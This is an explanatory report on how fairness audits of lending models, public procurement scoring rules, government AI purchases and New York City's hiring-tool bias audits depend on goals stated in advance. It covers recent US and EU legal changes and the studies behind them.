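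The profit test provides little evidence about whether lenders are fair in deciding who gets a loan. If a lender rejected half of its minority applicants at random and gave the rest fair terms, their loans would be as profitable as anyone else's. The estimates of race and sex are also imperfect, and the main results come from one platform. Because the loans ran through the Covid-19 pandemic, part of the gap could reflect economic shocks that hit some groups harder and that no lender could have foreseen in 2019.

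### What lenders test

Lenders have had to avoid discrimination for about 50 years, and have used scoring models for most of that time. But until recently, outsiders knew little about how lenders checked those models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists with experience of this work.

Everyone interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. The team usually begins by sorting models by risk. Models that determine loan approval or pricing get the closest scrutiny.

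The team then reviews the model's input variables for proxies. Some lenders keep colour-coded lists in which red variables are banned, yellow ones need more analysis and green ones have a clear connection to credit. For the riskiest models, the team also measures disparities, often with selection-rate ratios. It usually checks only race and sex, although the law also covers other traits, such as age and religion.

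One lender instead compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treated the model as low-risk if the predictions did not widen the historical gap. This test can detect the kind of miscalibration that Coots and colleagues found. But it can't show that a disparity is necessary, because another model might predict the same average risk for each group and still approve more borrowers from the disadvantaged group who would repay.

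### How they search for alternatives

When a model produces a large disparity, most of the lenders use drop-one analysis. They remove one variable, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrinks without much loss of performance. Then they put the variable back and try the next.

This made sense when models had a dozen variables. A modern model may have hundreds, many with overlapping information. If ten variables all reflect where someone lives, removing one changes little because the other nine still carry that information. Several people told Black and colleagues that the method no longer works, but a former regulator said most companies go no further.

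A few lenders do much more, building thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings, then choosing the one with the least disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. One engineer's legal department approved such a search because the search used data on race only to compare finished models. At the other extreme, one bank often skipped statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data, a lawyer there said, partly because the bank was not sure what it would change.

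Fear of disparate treatment claims explains some of this caution. Many lenders do not let model developers see data on race, or even the results of disparity tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its developers a tool that reports disparities but limited how often they could use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out a good deal about applicants' race.

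### How much accuracy will they give up?

The lenders all wanted borrowers to repay, but they measured success differently. Some used AUC, some used accuracy, and others forecast the dollars they would lose. Some used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), which measures how well a model separates defaulters from people who repay. If the best cut-off catches 70% of defaulters but also refuses 20% of good borrowers, the KS is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

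One specialist told Black and colleagues that some modellers with a KS of 0.50 would reject an alternative with 0.49. Suppose the lender that earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 600 on a default has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default. Its model has a KS of 0.50 because it refuses 70% of defaulters and 20% of good borrowers. The lender therefore approves 720 good borrowers and 30 defaulters, for a profit of 54,000 dollars. If the alternative refuses only 69% of defaulters, the lender makes one more bad loan and loses 600 dollars, or 1.1% of its profit. If the alternative refuses 21% of good borrowers, the lender makes nine fewer good loans and loses 900 dollars, or 1.7%. The KS is 0.49 in both cases, so neither the modellers nor the fair lending team can tell from it alone which loss the lender would take.

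Several lenders would not accept any loss of model performance. One specialist complained of modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Some people pointed out that the same lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as the economy changed before they retrained it. If a lender accepts that loss for convenience, it's hard to see why it should refuse a smaller one to reduce disparity.

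### Who decides?

The business side of a lender makes the final decision on whether to adopt a less discriminatory model. The fair lending team advises and has to argue its case each time, while executives weigh the cost of the new model against the legal risk of keeping the old one. Executives usually also decide how much performance the lender can give up, which determines whether an alternative counts as equally good. One outside specialist called this question "the source of half of my misery in life".

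A lender that keeps its model despite a disparity writes a memo for regulators listing the variables, the test results, any alternatives it found and why it rejected them. Such records could be valuable to an auditor. But one engineer said many lenders care more about appearing to search credibly than about finding an alternative.

The 35 participants don't represent the whole industry. None worked at a smaller lender or for a state regulator, and people who agree to discuss fair lending may take it more seriously than others. The interviews are good evidence that practice varies widely, but not good evidence of how common each practice is.

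### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to assess applicants for bank loans. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted loan applications that differed only in the applicant's university. It found that a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

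Later that year, Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model as an independent monitor. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than White applicants. It then searched for models that would narrow the gap.

The monitor's final report, published in March 2024, describes an impasse over whether a less discriminatory model the monitor had identified performed well enough to meet Upstart's business needs. The monitor thought that a small loss of accuracy, within the range of statistical uncertainty, should not rule a model out. Upstart was unwilling to accept the loss. The monitor could recommend a model but could not require Upstart to use it.

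This was close to an ideal audit. Both sides accepted that the model should predict repayment, and the monitor had access to the company's data and several years to work. They still could not agree, because nobody had fixed the tolerance in advance. In the interviews by Black and colleagues, several people said they would welcome a number from the regulator, but they never got one.

### What changed in federal law

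In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a statute or overturn a court ruling.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the most important agency for consumer lending. Its Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in credit. The old version of Regulation B said that Congress had intended the Act to cover disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". In April 2026 the bureau issued a rule, effective July 21, that says the Act does not provide for that test. The new commentary still forbids lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies with intent to favour or disadvantage a group.

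CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which explains the rule, relies mainly on the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under statutes that refer to an action's effects as well as its motive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the bureau finds no language about effects in it.

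Opponents reply that the Supreme Court interpreted similar words in *Griggs*. They also cite a 1976 Senate report, which says courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices and names *Griggs* as a guide. The bureau acknowledges this history but gives the text more weight.

The state of the case law is disputed. The bureau said in its proposal that no court had specifically ruled on whether the Act covers disparate impact, whereas Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Since its *Loper Bright* ruling in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge hearing a private claim could reject the bureau's view.

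The bureau also argued that disparate impact liability may push lenders to consider race when they design their policies. The interviews give this argument mixed support. Lenders took great care to keep data on race away from the people who built their models, which is the opposite of what the bureau feared. But a lender that picks the least discriminatory of several finished models uses data on race to choose its policy, even if the policy itself ignores applicants' race.

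Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August.

### The lawsuits against the new rule

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to strike down the bureau's rule. Two advocacy organisations, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first case in Washington, DC, in May 2026 with two companies that help lenders test their models. They argue that the rule contradicts the Act and that the bureau did not follow proper procedure.

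According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case is pending. The parties will keep filing written arguments until January 12, 2027, and the rule remains in force in the meantime. The loser will probably appeal, according to the blog, and the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second case in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. According to a press release from the plaintiffs' side, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the case also challenges the bureau's new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

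### Mortgages and housing law

Mortgage lenders must also comply with a second federal statute, the Fair Housing Act. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this law allows disparate impact claims, but it set limits on them. For example, the plaintiff must identify a particular policy that causes the disparity.

HUD (2026), the US housing department, proposed in January to remove its own regulation on disparate impact. Removing it would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision, and private plaintiffs could still sue. As NCLC explains, the Act also covers home equity and home improvement loans. It doesn't cover most car loans, credit cards or unsecured personal loans like those in the fintech study.

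### New Jersey and California

State law can fill that gap, and some states have made their rules stricter or clearer as federal agencies have retreated. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. To defend a practice with a disparate impact, an institution must have a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and the defence fails if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), an interest is "substantial" only if it is a core interest directly related to what the institution does.

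This definition limits which goals a lender can cite. Repayment is clearly a core interest of a lender. A lender would find it harder to defend charging 25% to a borrower whose risk accounts for only 16.4%, unless it could show that it needs the difference to compensate for uncertainty.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop the New Jersey rules, which its lawyers call "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the association, argues that businesses can reliably avoid liability only by sorting their customers by race. It also says the state has dropped the protections that the Supreme Court required in 2015 and is forcing businesses to violate the principle of equal treatment.

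The argument is strongest against a rule that punishes unequal outcomes as such. New Jersey's rules still let a lender justify a disparity, but a lender that can't predict which alternatives a court will accept may decide that equal approval rates are safest. A clear goal and a published tolerance would reduce the pressure to equalize rates.

Under California's housing discrimination statute, which covers mortgages, a business must show that its practice is necessary for an important purpose, that the practice effectively serves this purpose, and that the purpose is compelling enough to override the discriminatory effect. The court must also consider whether a feasible alternative would serve the purpose equally well or better. A judge may therefore have to weigh the goal itself against the harm, which can't be done by comparing models.

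California offers less protection for other loans. Its general civil rights law for businesses, the Unruh Act, usually requires proof of intentional discrimination. A disparate impact claim may therefore be strong against a mortgage lender but weak against a company that makes unsecured loans, even if both use the same model.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate of each applicant's college. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

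### Why would a lender still compare models?

Mortgage lenders and companies that operate in states with strict laws still have a clear legal reason to test for disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), an analysis for lenders, advises them not to abandon this testing, because liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A national lender may find it simpler to test one model than to maintain a separate one for each state.

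For other loans, the federal risk is smaller but remains. Borrowers have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a court could decide within that time that the Act does cover disparate impact. The Act also protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could therefore argue that it is protected for decisions made while the new rule is in force, but this defense would not cover its earlier decisions.

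Comparing models also helps a lender defend itself against a claim of intentional discrimination. For example, a lender that has tested its model with and without postcodes can show that they improve its predictions or, if they don't, remove them before anyone sues.

There can be a commercial reason too. Women on the fintech platform paid more than their risk justified, so a competitor that judged their risk better could have offered them lower rates and still made a profit. One industry group told the bureau that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people, whatever their race or sex.

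That incentive leads lenders to look for more profitable models, but not for equally profitable ones that discriminate less, since the search costs money and switching wouldn't increase their profit. Disparate impact law was meant to make lenders look for these less discriminatory alternatives. One bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk, the bank would not review its models for fairness at all.

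Most of that pressure came from regulators, who routinely sent examiners into lenders' offices whether or not anyone had complained. The people interviewed worried much more about these examinations than about lawsuits. Before it changed the rule, the bureau had already said it would no longer examine lenders for bias on the basis of statistics alone. State laws and private claims may preserve much of the formal liability without replacing the examiners. *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB's ECOA Overhaul* (Jensen, 2026) reports that SolasAI, one of the two testing companies that sued, alleges that clients have paused their contracts because of the new rule. The company has a financial interest in saying so, but its account fits what lenders' staff said about why they did the work.

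## What does government procurement show about stating goals in advance?

Cities choose between bidders much as lenders choose between applicants, but the law often requires cities to announce beforehand how they will choose. Fagan names government contracting, alongside lending, as a field whose goals are already clear. Citing section 252.043 of the Texas Local Government Code, he says a city generally wants the lowest bidder, with some leeway for quality, so anyone can measure how well the city meets that goal.

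### What the Texas statute requires

The Texas Legislature's *Purchasing and Contracting Authority of Municipalities* fits Fagan's description for one kind of contract. A city that uses sealed bids to build roads, bridges, water plants or similar works must choose the lowest responsible bidder, roughly the cheapest firm able to do the job. Projects of $1.5 million or less are an exception.

For most other goods and services, the city may choose either the lowest responsible bidder or the one that offers the "best value". To judge value, it may consider eight things:

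- the price
- the reputation of the bidder and its products
- their quality
- how well they meet the city's needs
- the bidder's past relationship with the city
- the effect on the city's ability to follow rules on contracting with "historically underutilized businesses" and with nonprofits that employ people with disabilities
- the total long-term cost
- any other relevant criterion listed in the request for bids

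This is a much vaguer goal than low cost. When a city asks for sealed bids, these provisions only require it to warn bidders that it may use either standard. It doesn't have to rank or weight the eight criteria. It could then justify choosing a cheap bid by its price or an expensive one by the bidder's reputation, which is the kind of discretion Fagan objects to in university admissions.

The statute is stricter about requests for proposals, which let a city negotiate with bidders before it decides. The city must state the relative importance of price and the other factors, and choose accordingly. Federal agencies follow a similar rule for negotiated contracts. They must say whether the other factors together are significantly more important than price, about as important, or significantly less important, but they don't have to give numerical weights.

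Even the lowest-bid rule relies on a proxy, because the final bill may be higher than the bid. Francesco Decarolis (2014) studied Italian buyers that began awarding works contracts to the lowest bidder. These buyers got lower winning prices, but also worse cost overruns and delays.

### Turning price and quality into one score

A scoring rule is a published formula that weights several criteria and combines them into one score, turning several goals into a single objective function. Suppose a city receives two bids. It scores each bid's quality out of 100 and its price by dividing the lowest price by the bid's own price and multiplying by 100.

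| | Bid X | Bid Y |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.0 million | $1.25 million |
| Quality score | 70 | 95 |
| Price score | 100 | 80 |
| Total with 60% on price | 88 | 86 |
| Total with 40% on price | 82 | 89 |

X wins if price counts for more than about 56%, and Y wins otherwise. The city therefore has to set the weights before it opens the bids, or it could justify either choice, as the committee could with Ana and Ben.

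Even with fixed weights, the city can change the winner if it can still choose how to turn prices into points. Some buyers give the lowest price 100 points and the highest price zero, with the rest in between. This method lowers Y's price score from 80 to 0, so X wins 82 to 57 even though price counts for only 40% of the total.

Another weakness of the formula in the table is that each price score depends on the other bids. Suppose price counts for 60% and a third firm bids $600,000 with a quality score of 5. It comes last with 62 points, but its bid lowers the price scores of the other two, so X falls to 64 points and Y to 66.8. Y now wins, although neither X nor Y has changed its bid. Y's owner would therefore have a reason to ask a friend to submit a low-priced bid that has no chance of winning.

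A city can avoid both problems by stating how many dollars each quality point is worth. At $12,000 a point, Y's 25 extra points are worth $300,000, more than its extra price of $250,000. At $8,000 a point, they are worth only $200,000, so X is the better buy. A third bid can't change how X and Y compare.

California's transport department has used a rule of this kind for some highway contracts. Each firm bids a price and a number of days, and the department adds a fixed charge per day to reflect what lane closures cost drivers. At $10,000 a day, a bid of $10.6 million and 120 days counts as $11.8 million and beats a bid of $10 million and 200 days, which counts as $12 million. Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari (2011) compared similar projects from 2003 to 2008 and found that firms finished 30% to 40% faster under this rule, and that the benefit to commuters was greater than the extra cost.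 The rule worked well partly because the department could count days, which is much easier than scoring the quality of a social worker's visits.

A published rule also helps fairness auditors. Suppose a city gives bidders points for their past relationship with the city, as Texas allows, and few minority-owned firms have worked for it before. With the bids and the weights, an auditor can remove those points, recalculate the winners and see how many contracts would have gone to different firms. The auditor can then check whether firms with a long relationship with the city deliver better work.

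### The European rule on weights

The European Union goes further than Texas. Article 67 of its *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires public buyers to state the relative weight of each award criterion in the procurement documents, unless they choose on price alone. A buyer may give a range instead of an exact weight. A buyer that cannot set weights, for objective reasons, must list the criteria in order of importance. The criteria must relate to the contract and must not give the buyer "an unrestricted freedom of choice".

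These exceptions leave some room for discretion. If the weight on price can range from 50% to 60%, the city in the example could still choose either bid. An order of importance is even less precise, because price would come first with a weight of either 51% or 90%.

The European Court of Justice's ruling in *TNS Dimarso* (2016), made under an earlier directive, shows how a buyer can publish weights and then fail to apply them. The Flemish Region of Belgium wanted a large housing survey and announced that quality and price would each count for 50%. Its evaluators rated the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low. Three of the four bids got "high", and the cheapest of these, from Ipsos at €913,570, won. Dimarso, which had bid €987,360, sued.

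Three bidders tied on quality, so price alone decided between them. Under the formula in the table, Ipsos would have scored about 92 on price and Dimarso about 85. With quality and price weighted equally, Dimarso would have beaten Ipsos if its quality score had been at least 7 points higher. The evaluators could not record a difference of that size on their three-step scale.

The European Court of Justice held that a buyer doesn't have to publish its detailed method of evaluation, but that the method must not change the published weights. To prevent favouritism, the buyer should in principle settle the method before opening the bids. The judges thought the Flemish scale might have given price decisive weight, and left the Belgian court to check. The ruling gives evaluators flexibility but puts bidders at a disadvantage, because they can know the weights without knowing the formula that may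 decide the result.

In September 2026, the European Commission proposed that public buyers should normally have to judge bids on both price and quality. Quality would count for at least 30% of the score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Buyers could still choose on price alone if detailed specifications or contract terms ensured sufficient quality. They would have to explain that choice, which current EU law does not require, according to Clifford Chance's *EU public procurement reform* (2026), an analysis of a July draft. The law firm thinks lawmakers may well revise this part, because the Commission's own review board had criticised it.

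In the example, the 30% minimum would let the city choose either bid, since price could count for anything up to 70%. The 50% minimum would guarantee that Y wins. Lawmakers who set such a minimum therefore decide part of each buyer's objective function.

Under the proposal, "quality" can include technical merit, the environment, working conditions, innovation and security, in whatever proportions the buyer chooses. A coalition of campaigners and trade unions objects, in the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026), that all these aims would have to share a fixed portion of the score, so more weight for one would mean less for the others. This is a real drawback for the campaigners, but any scoring rule has it, and a buyer that publishes no weights makes the same trade-offs without disclosing them.

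### Does discretion lead to worse purchases?

Strict rules make a buyer easier to check, but they may stop a good buyer from using what it knows. Economists have tested this by studying the contract values at which the law changes how much freedom buyers have.

*The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2016) compares public works contracts in Italy on either side of a threshold. Buyers had to hold an open auction above the threshold, but could more easily restrict the auction to invited firms below it. Contracts just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be much alike, so the researchers could attribute differences in results to the buyer's discretion.

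Giving buyers discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the observed outcomes were no worse and may have been better. A buyer may keep inviting a firm because the owner is a friend or because the firm finishes on time, and these results suggest that reliability was at least as common a reason as friendship. They reveal little about fairness to newcomers, who can't win an auction if nobody invites them.

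*Procurement with Manipulation*, a later paper by Coviello, Guglielmo, Clarissa Lotti and colleagues, found that many Italian buyers adjusted the value of contracts to stay just below such thresholds. This happened in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected officials. Where buyers do this, threshold studies are harder to interpret, because the contracts just below the threshold may be the ones for which buyers most wanted discretion.

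Ferenc Szucs faced the same problem in Hungary, where a reform let buyers skip open auctions for contracts below a certain expected value. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), he reports that buyers responded by setting many expected values just under the limit. After separating this manipulation from the effect of discretion itself, he found that discretion raised prices and moved contracts to less productive firms.

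In 2011, the Italian government let municipalities negotiate larger public works contracts with firms they chose. Politically connected firms then won a bigger share of the contracts, and the average winner was less productive. The harm was concentrated in the weaker administrations.

Outright corruption seems to explain only part of this. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* used a confidential database of Italian firms and officials under investigation for corruption. A large increase in discretionary procedures in the 2000s led to only a minimal increase in contracts won by the investigated firms. Discretion was associated with corruption only in auctions that had fewer bidders than the rules required, or that were decided by a scoring rule with room for judgement instead of by price alone. Investigators don't catch everyone, so the study may miss quieter forms of favouritism.

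The strongest evidence for discretion comes from an experiment that Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat (2021) ran with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. It involved 600 officials who bought everyday supplies, such as paper and pens, for public offices. Government accountants normally had to approve each purchase. The researchers randomly gave some officials more freedom from the accountants, some performance pay, some both and some neither.

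In Punjab, the accountants who enforced purchasing rules were a large part of the reason the government paid high prices. Giving purchasing officers more freedom but no performance pay cut prices by 9% without reducing quality. The saving was larger where accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay did little on average, and worked only where accountants did not cause delays.

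Erica Bosio, Simeon Djankov, Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2022) compared procurement laws and results in 187 countries. Stricter laws were associated with better results only in countries where the public sector had little capacity. This is a correlation, and countries differ in many other ways, but it fits the Italian finding that weaker administrations did the most harm with their new freedom. Discretion lets competent buyers reward reliable firms, but it also lets weak or biased buyers reward their friends.

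The two reforms also gave buyers different kinds of freedom. Officials in Punjab gained freedom over how to buy a standard item, but success still meant a low price for the same quality, which the researchers could measure. Buyers in Hungary gained freedom over which firms could compete. Neither reform let buyers redefine success after seeing the bids. The Punjab result therefore suggests that an institution can safely leave more of the method to its staff when its goal is clear, but it doesn't support leaving the goal vague.

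### Croson and the demand for measured discrimination

A separate line of cases concerns what a government must prove before it favours minority-owned firms in public contracting. The main one is *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989). Richmond, Virginia, required its main contractors to subcontract at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned firms. About half the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had received 0.67% of its main construction contracts over five years.

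The Supreme Court struck the rule down. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that Richmond had compared the minority share of its contracts with the minority share of its population, even though most residents don't run construction firms. She said the city should have looked at how many minority-owned firms were qualified to do the work, which it didn't know. She wrote that the 30% figure was not tailored to any goal, "except perhaps outright racial balancing".

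Since then, governments have commissioned "disparity studies" to make the right comparison. Suppose minority-owned firms make up 20% of the qualified electrical contractors in a city and receive 8% of the money it spends on electrical work. The ratio is 8/20, or 0.4. Consultants often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a substantial disparity, as in the four-fifths rule. If the city instead compared spending with the minority share of its population, say 50%, the ratio would be 0.16, which would greatly exaggerate the disparity. A low ratio can also have causes other than discrimination, such as firms being too small for large contracts, so studies often add statistical controls and interviews.

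A government with a strong enough disparity study could use explicit numbers, for example in a price adjustment. With a 10% adjustment, the buyer treats a $1 million bid from an ordinary firm as if it were $1.1 million, so a disadvantaged firm can win with a bid of $1.08 million. The government pays $80,000 more, and everyone can see the size of the preference. In 2008, a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department programme that used such an adjustment. As Ho and Xiang emphasise, it did so because the disparity studies were weak, not because the method itself was forbidden.

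### Firmer ground for adjusting algorithms?

Ho and Xiang argue that the contracting cases suit algorithms much better than the university cases. Any adjustment inside an algorithm is a number, like Michigan's 20 points, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Gratz*. In contracting, courts asked how much discrimination the government was responsible for and whether the remedy was the right size, and answering both questions requires measurement.

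Under this approach, the University of Michigan would have to measure the effect of its own past practices. In Ho and Xiang's hypothetical example, the university finds that preferences for the children of alumni put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, which might justify a 20-point correction.

The approach can also show that an adjustment would be a mistake. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court accepted separate models for men and women to predict whether defendants would reoffend, because women had much lower recorded rates of reoffending. But if courts had been more lenient towards women than towards men who did the same things, the records would understate how often women reoffend. A separate model for women would then build that leniency into future predictions. An agency would need to measure the bias before deciding whether to use one model or two.

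Ho and Xiang acknowledge that the argument leaves out harm a government can't trace to itself. If an agency trains a hiring model on a technology company's records, the bias may come from the company. *Croson* does let a government act when it has been a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market, for example by paying contractors who exclude minority-owned firms, but the agency still has to identify that discrimination specifically. An agency with no history may have nothing it is allowed to correct, even if it can predict that its model will treat groups unequally.

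In 2020, Ho and Xiang warned that the courts might change the doctrine. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard rejected the diversity argument for using race but preserved the remedial one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that one of the few interests that can justify using race is remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. Ho and Xiang's main comparison therefore still holds.

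But that wording makes the remedy too narrow for their example. Preferences for the children of alumni have generally been lawful, so a correction for their effects would probably fail. An agency would have to show that it, or a market it took part in, had broken the law, and that evidence could also help people sue it.

Lower courts have since applied the test strictly to contracting. In July 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled in *Ultima Services Corp. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* on the 8(a) programme, which reserves some federal contracts for disadvantaged small businesses. The judge barred the government from presuming that members of certain racial groups were socially disadvantaged, partly because the government had no stated goals for the presumption and didn't check whether a group was underrepresented in the industry concerned. Without such goals and checks, it could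 not measure whether the presumption was working. In 2024, federal judges in Texas and Kentucky ruled against similar presumptions in two other programmes.

The executive branch has retreated as well. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1965 order that required affirmative action by federal contractors. In October 2025, the Transportation Department removed presumptions based on race and sex from its programme for disadvantaged firms, and now asks each owner to show individual disadvantage. An agency with good evidence of its own unlawful discrimination may still be able to rely on Ho and Xiang's argument, but few are likely to collect that evidence to adjust an algorithm.

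### When governments buy algorithms

A government that buys an algorithm has to state its goal both in its criteria for choosing a vendor and in the target outcome it sets for the product. Even a perfect scoring rule for vendors is little use if the winner builds a model that predicts the wrong thing.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-22, a memo that guides federal agencies on buying AI. It favours performance-based contracts, in which the agency describes the results it wants and how it will check them, and the vendor chooses the method. A companion memo, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" systems, such as those that largely determine who gets a public benefit. Before using one, an agency must test it and write down its intended purpose and expected benefit, and must keep monitoring the results afterwards. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

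Together, the memos call for much of what an auditor needs, but they don't specify how an agency should choose a target outcome or how much performance it should give up for a smaller disparity. The 2024 guidance they replaced directed agencies to look for significant disparities between groups and reduce them. The 2025 version refers more generally to effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

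In December 2025, the budget office added a memo on large language models that tells agencies to write two principles into their contracts, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". An agency can test whether a model gets historical dates right. Neutrality would be much harder to score because people who disagree about politics also disagree about which answers are neutral, so two honest agencies could test the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

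A purchase by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how much a broad statement of purpose can leave undecided. In 2014, the county's human services department asked for proposals to make better use of its data. It wanted to make service decisions more efficient and consistent, direct resources fairly to the most vulnerable people, and improve residents' health, safety and well-being. The department chose a team led by Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand.

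The county and the researchers then decided to build a tool for the county's child abuse hotline, where staff choose which reports to investigate. The tool, in use since 2016, scores each report from 1 to 20. It mainly predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the child again if staff did not investigate.

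Neither outcome appears among the three aims in the county's request. Removal is easy to find in the records, but it reflects decisions by officials and judges rather than measuring harm directly, so the model will also learn any bias in those decisions. The developers later checked the scores against hospital records, which the county's caseworkers don't control, and found that children with high scores were more likely to be treated for injuries. This supports the tool, though it doesn't show that removal is the best target.

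The choice of target affected the disparity too. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had followed the tool's scores automatically, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than reports about White children. The staff, who could overrule the tool, reduced the gap to 9 points.

An auditor can't tell from those two numbers whether the staff corrected the model's mistakes or missed children in danger. That depends on whether the tool should predict removals, injuries or something else, and each of the county's three aims fits several answers. If the county had named the outcome in its request, with the hospital records as a check, it could have asked every bidder to show how well its model predicted that outcome and how large a disparity the model produced.

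## What can an auditor do when the goal is unstated or written afterwards?

Allegheny County published three aims before it bought its screening tool, but none named an outcome to predict. Most private employers publish nothing about what they want from a hiring tool. An auditor can still measure how the tool treats different groups, propose a goal and ask the employer to correct it, or try to infer the goal from past decisions.

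### Counting selection rates in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires no stated goal. It bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

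The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of accepting or rejecting people, the rate is the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the "impact ratio", also called the selection-rate ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio.

The auditor doesn't have to find out what the job involves either. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under the Civil Rights Act, the question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 without answering that question.

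Even as a measure of disparity, the share of each group scoring above the median can be misleading. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-curve scores with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the lower-scoring group score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it takes about 6% of the higher-scoring group and 4% of the lower-scoring group, a ratio of 0.66.

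### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so the law has exposed some disparities that outsiders could not have seen before.

Missing data make the other results less reassuring. In 83% of the audits, the calculations left out applicants who had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change each ratio. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s succeeded, and the background of another x applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x).

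Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 known Hispanic applicants and 60% of the group with the highest selection rate, so the ratio between the two rates is 0.83. Another 40 applicants didn't state their ethnicity. If all 40 were Hispanic, the ratio would be 1.07 if the tool selected them all and 0.60 if it rejected them all. Where auditors disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, compared with 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

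The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their results don't measure how the tool treats people.

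*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How many employers comply?

Only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

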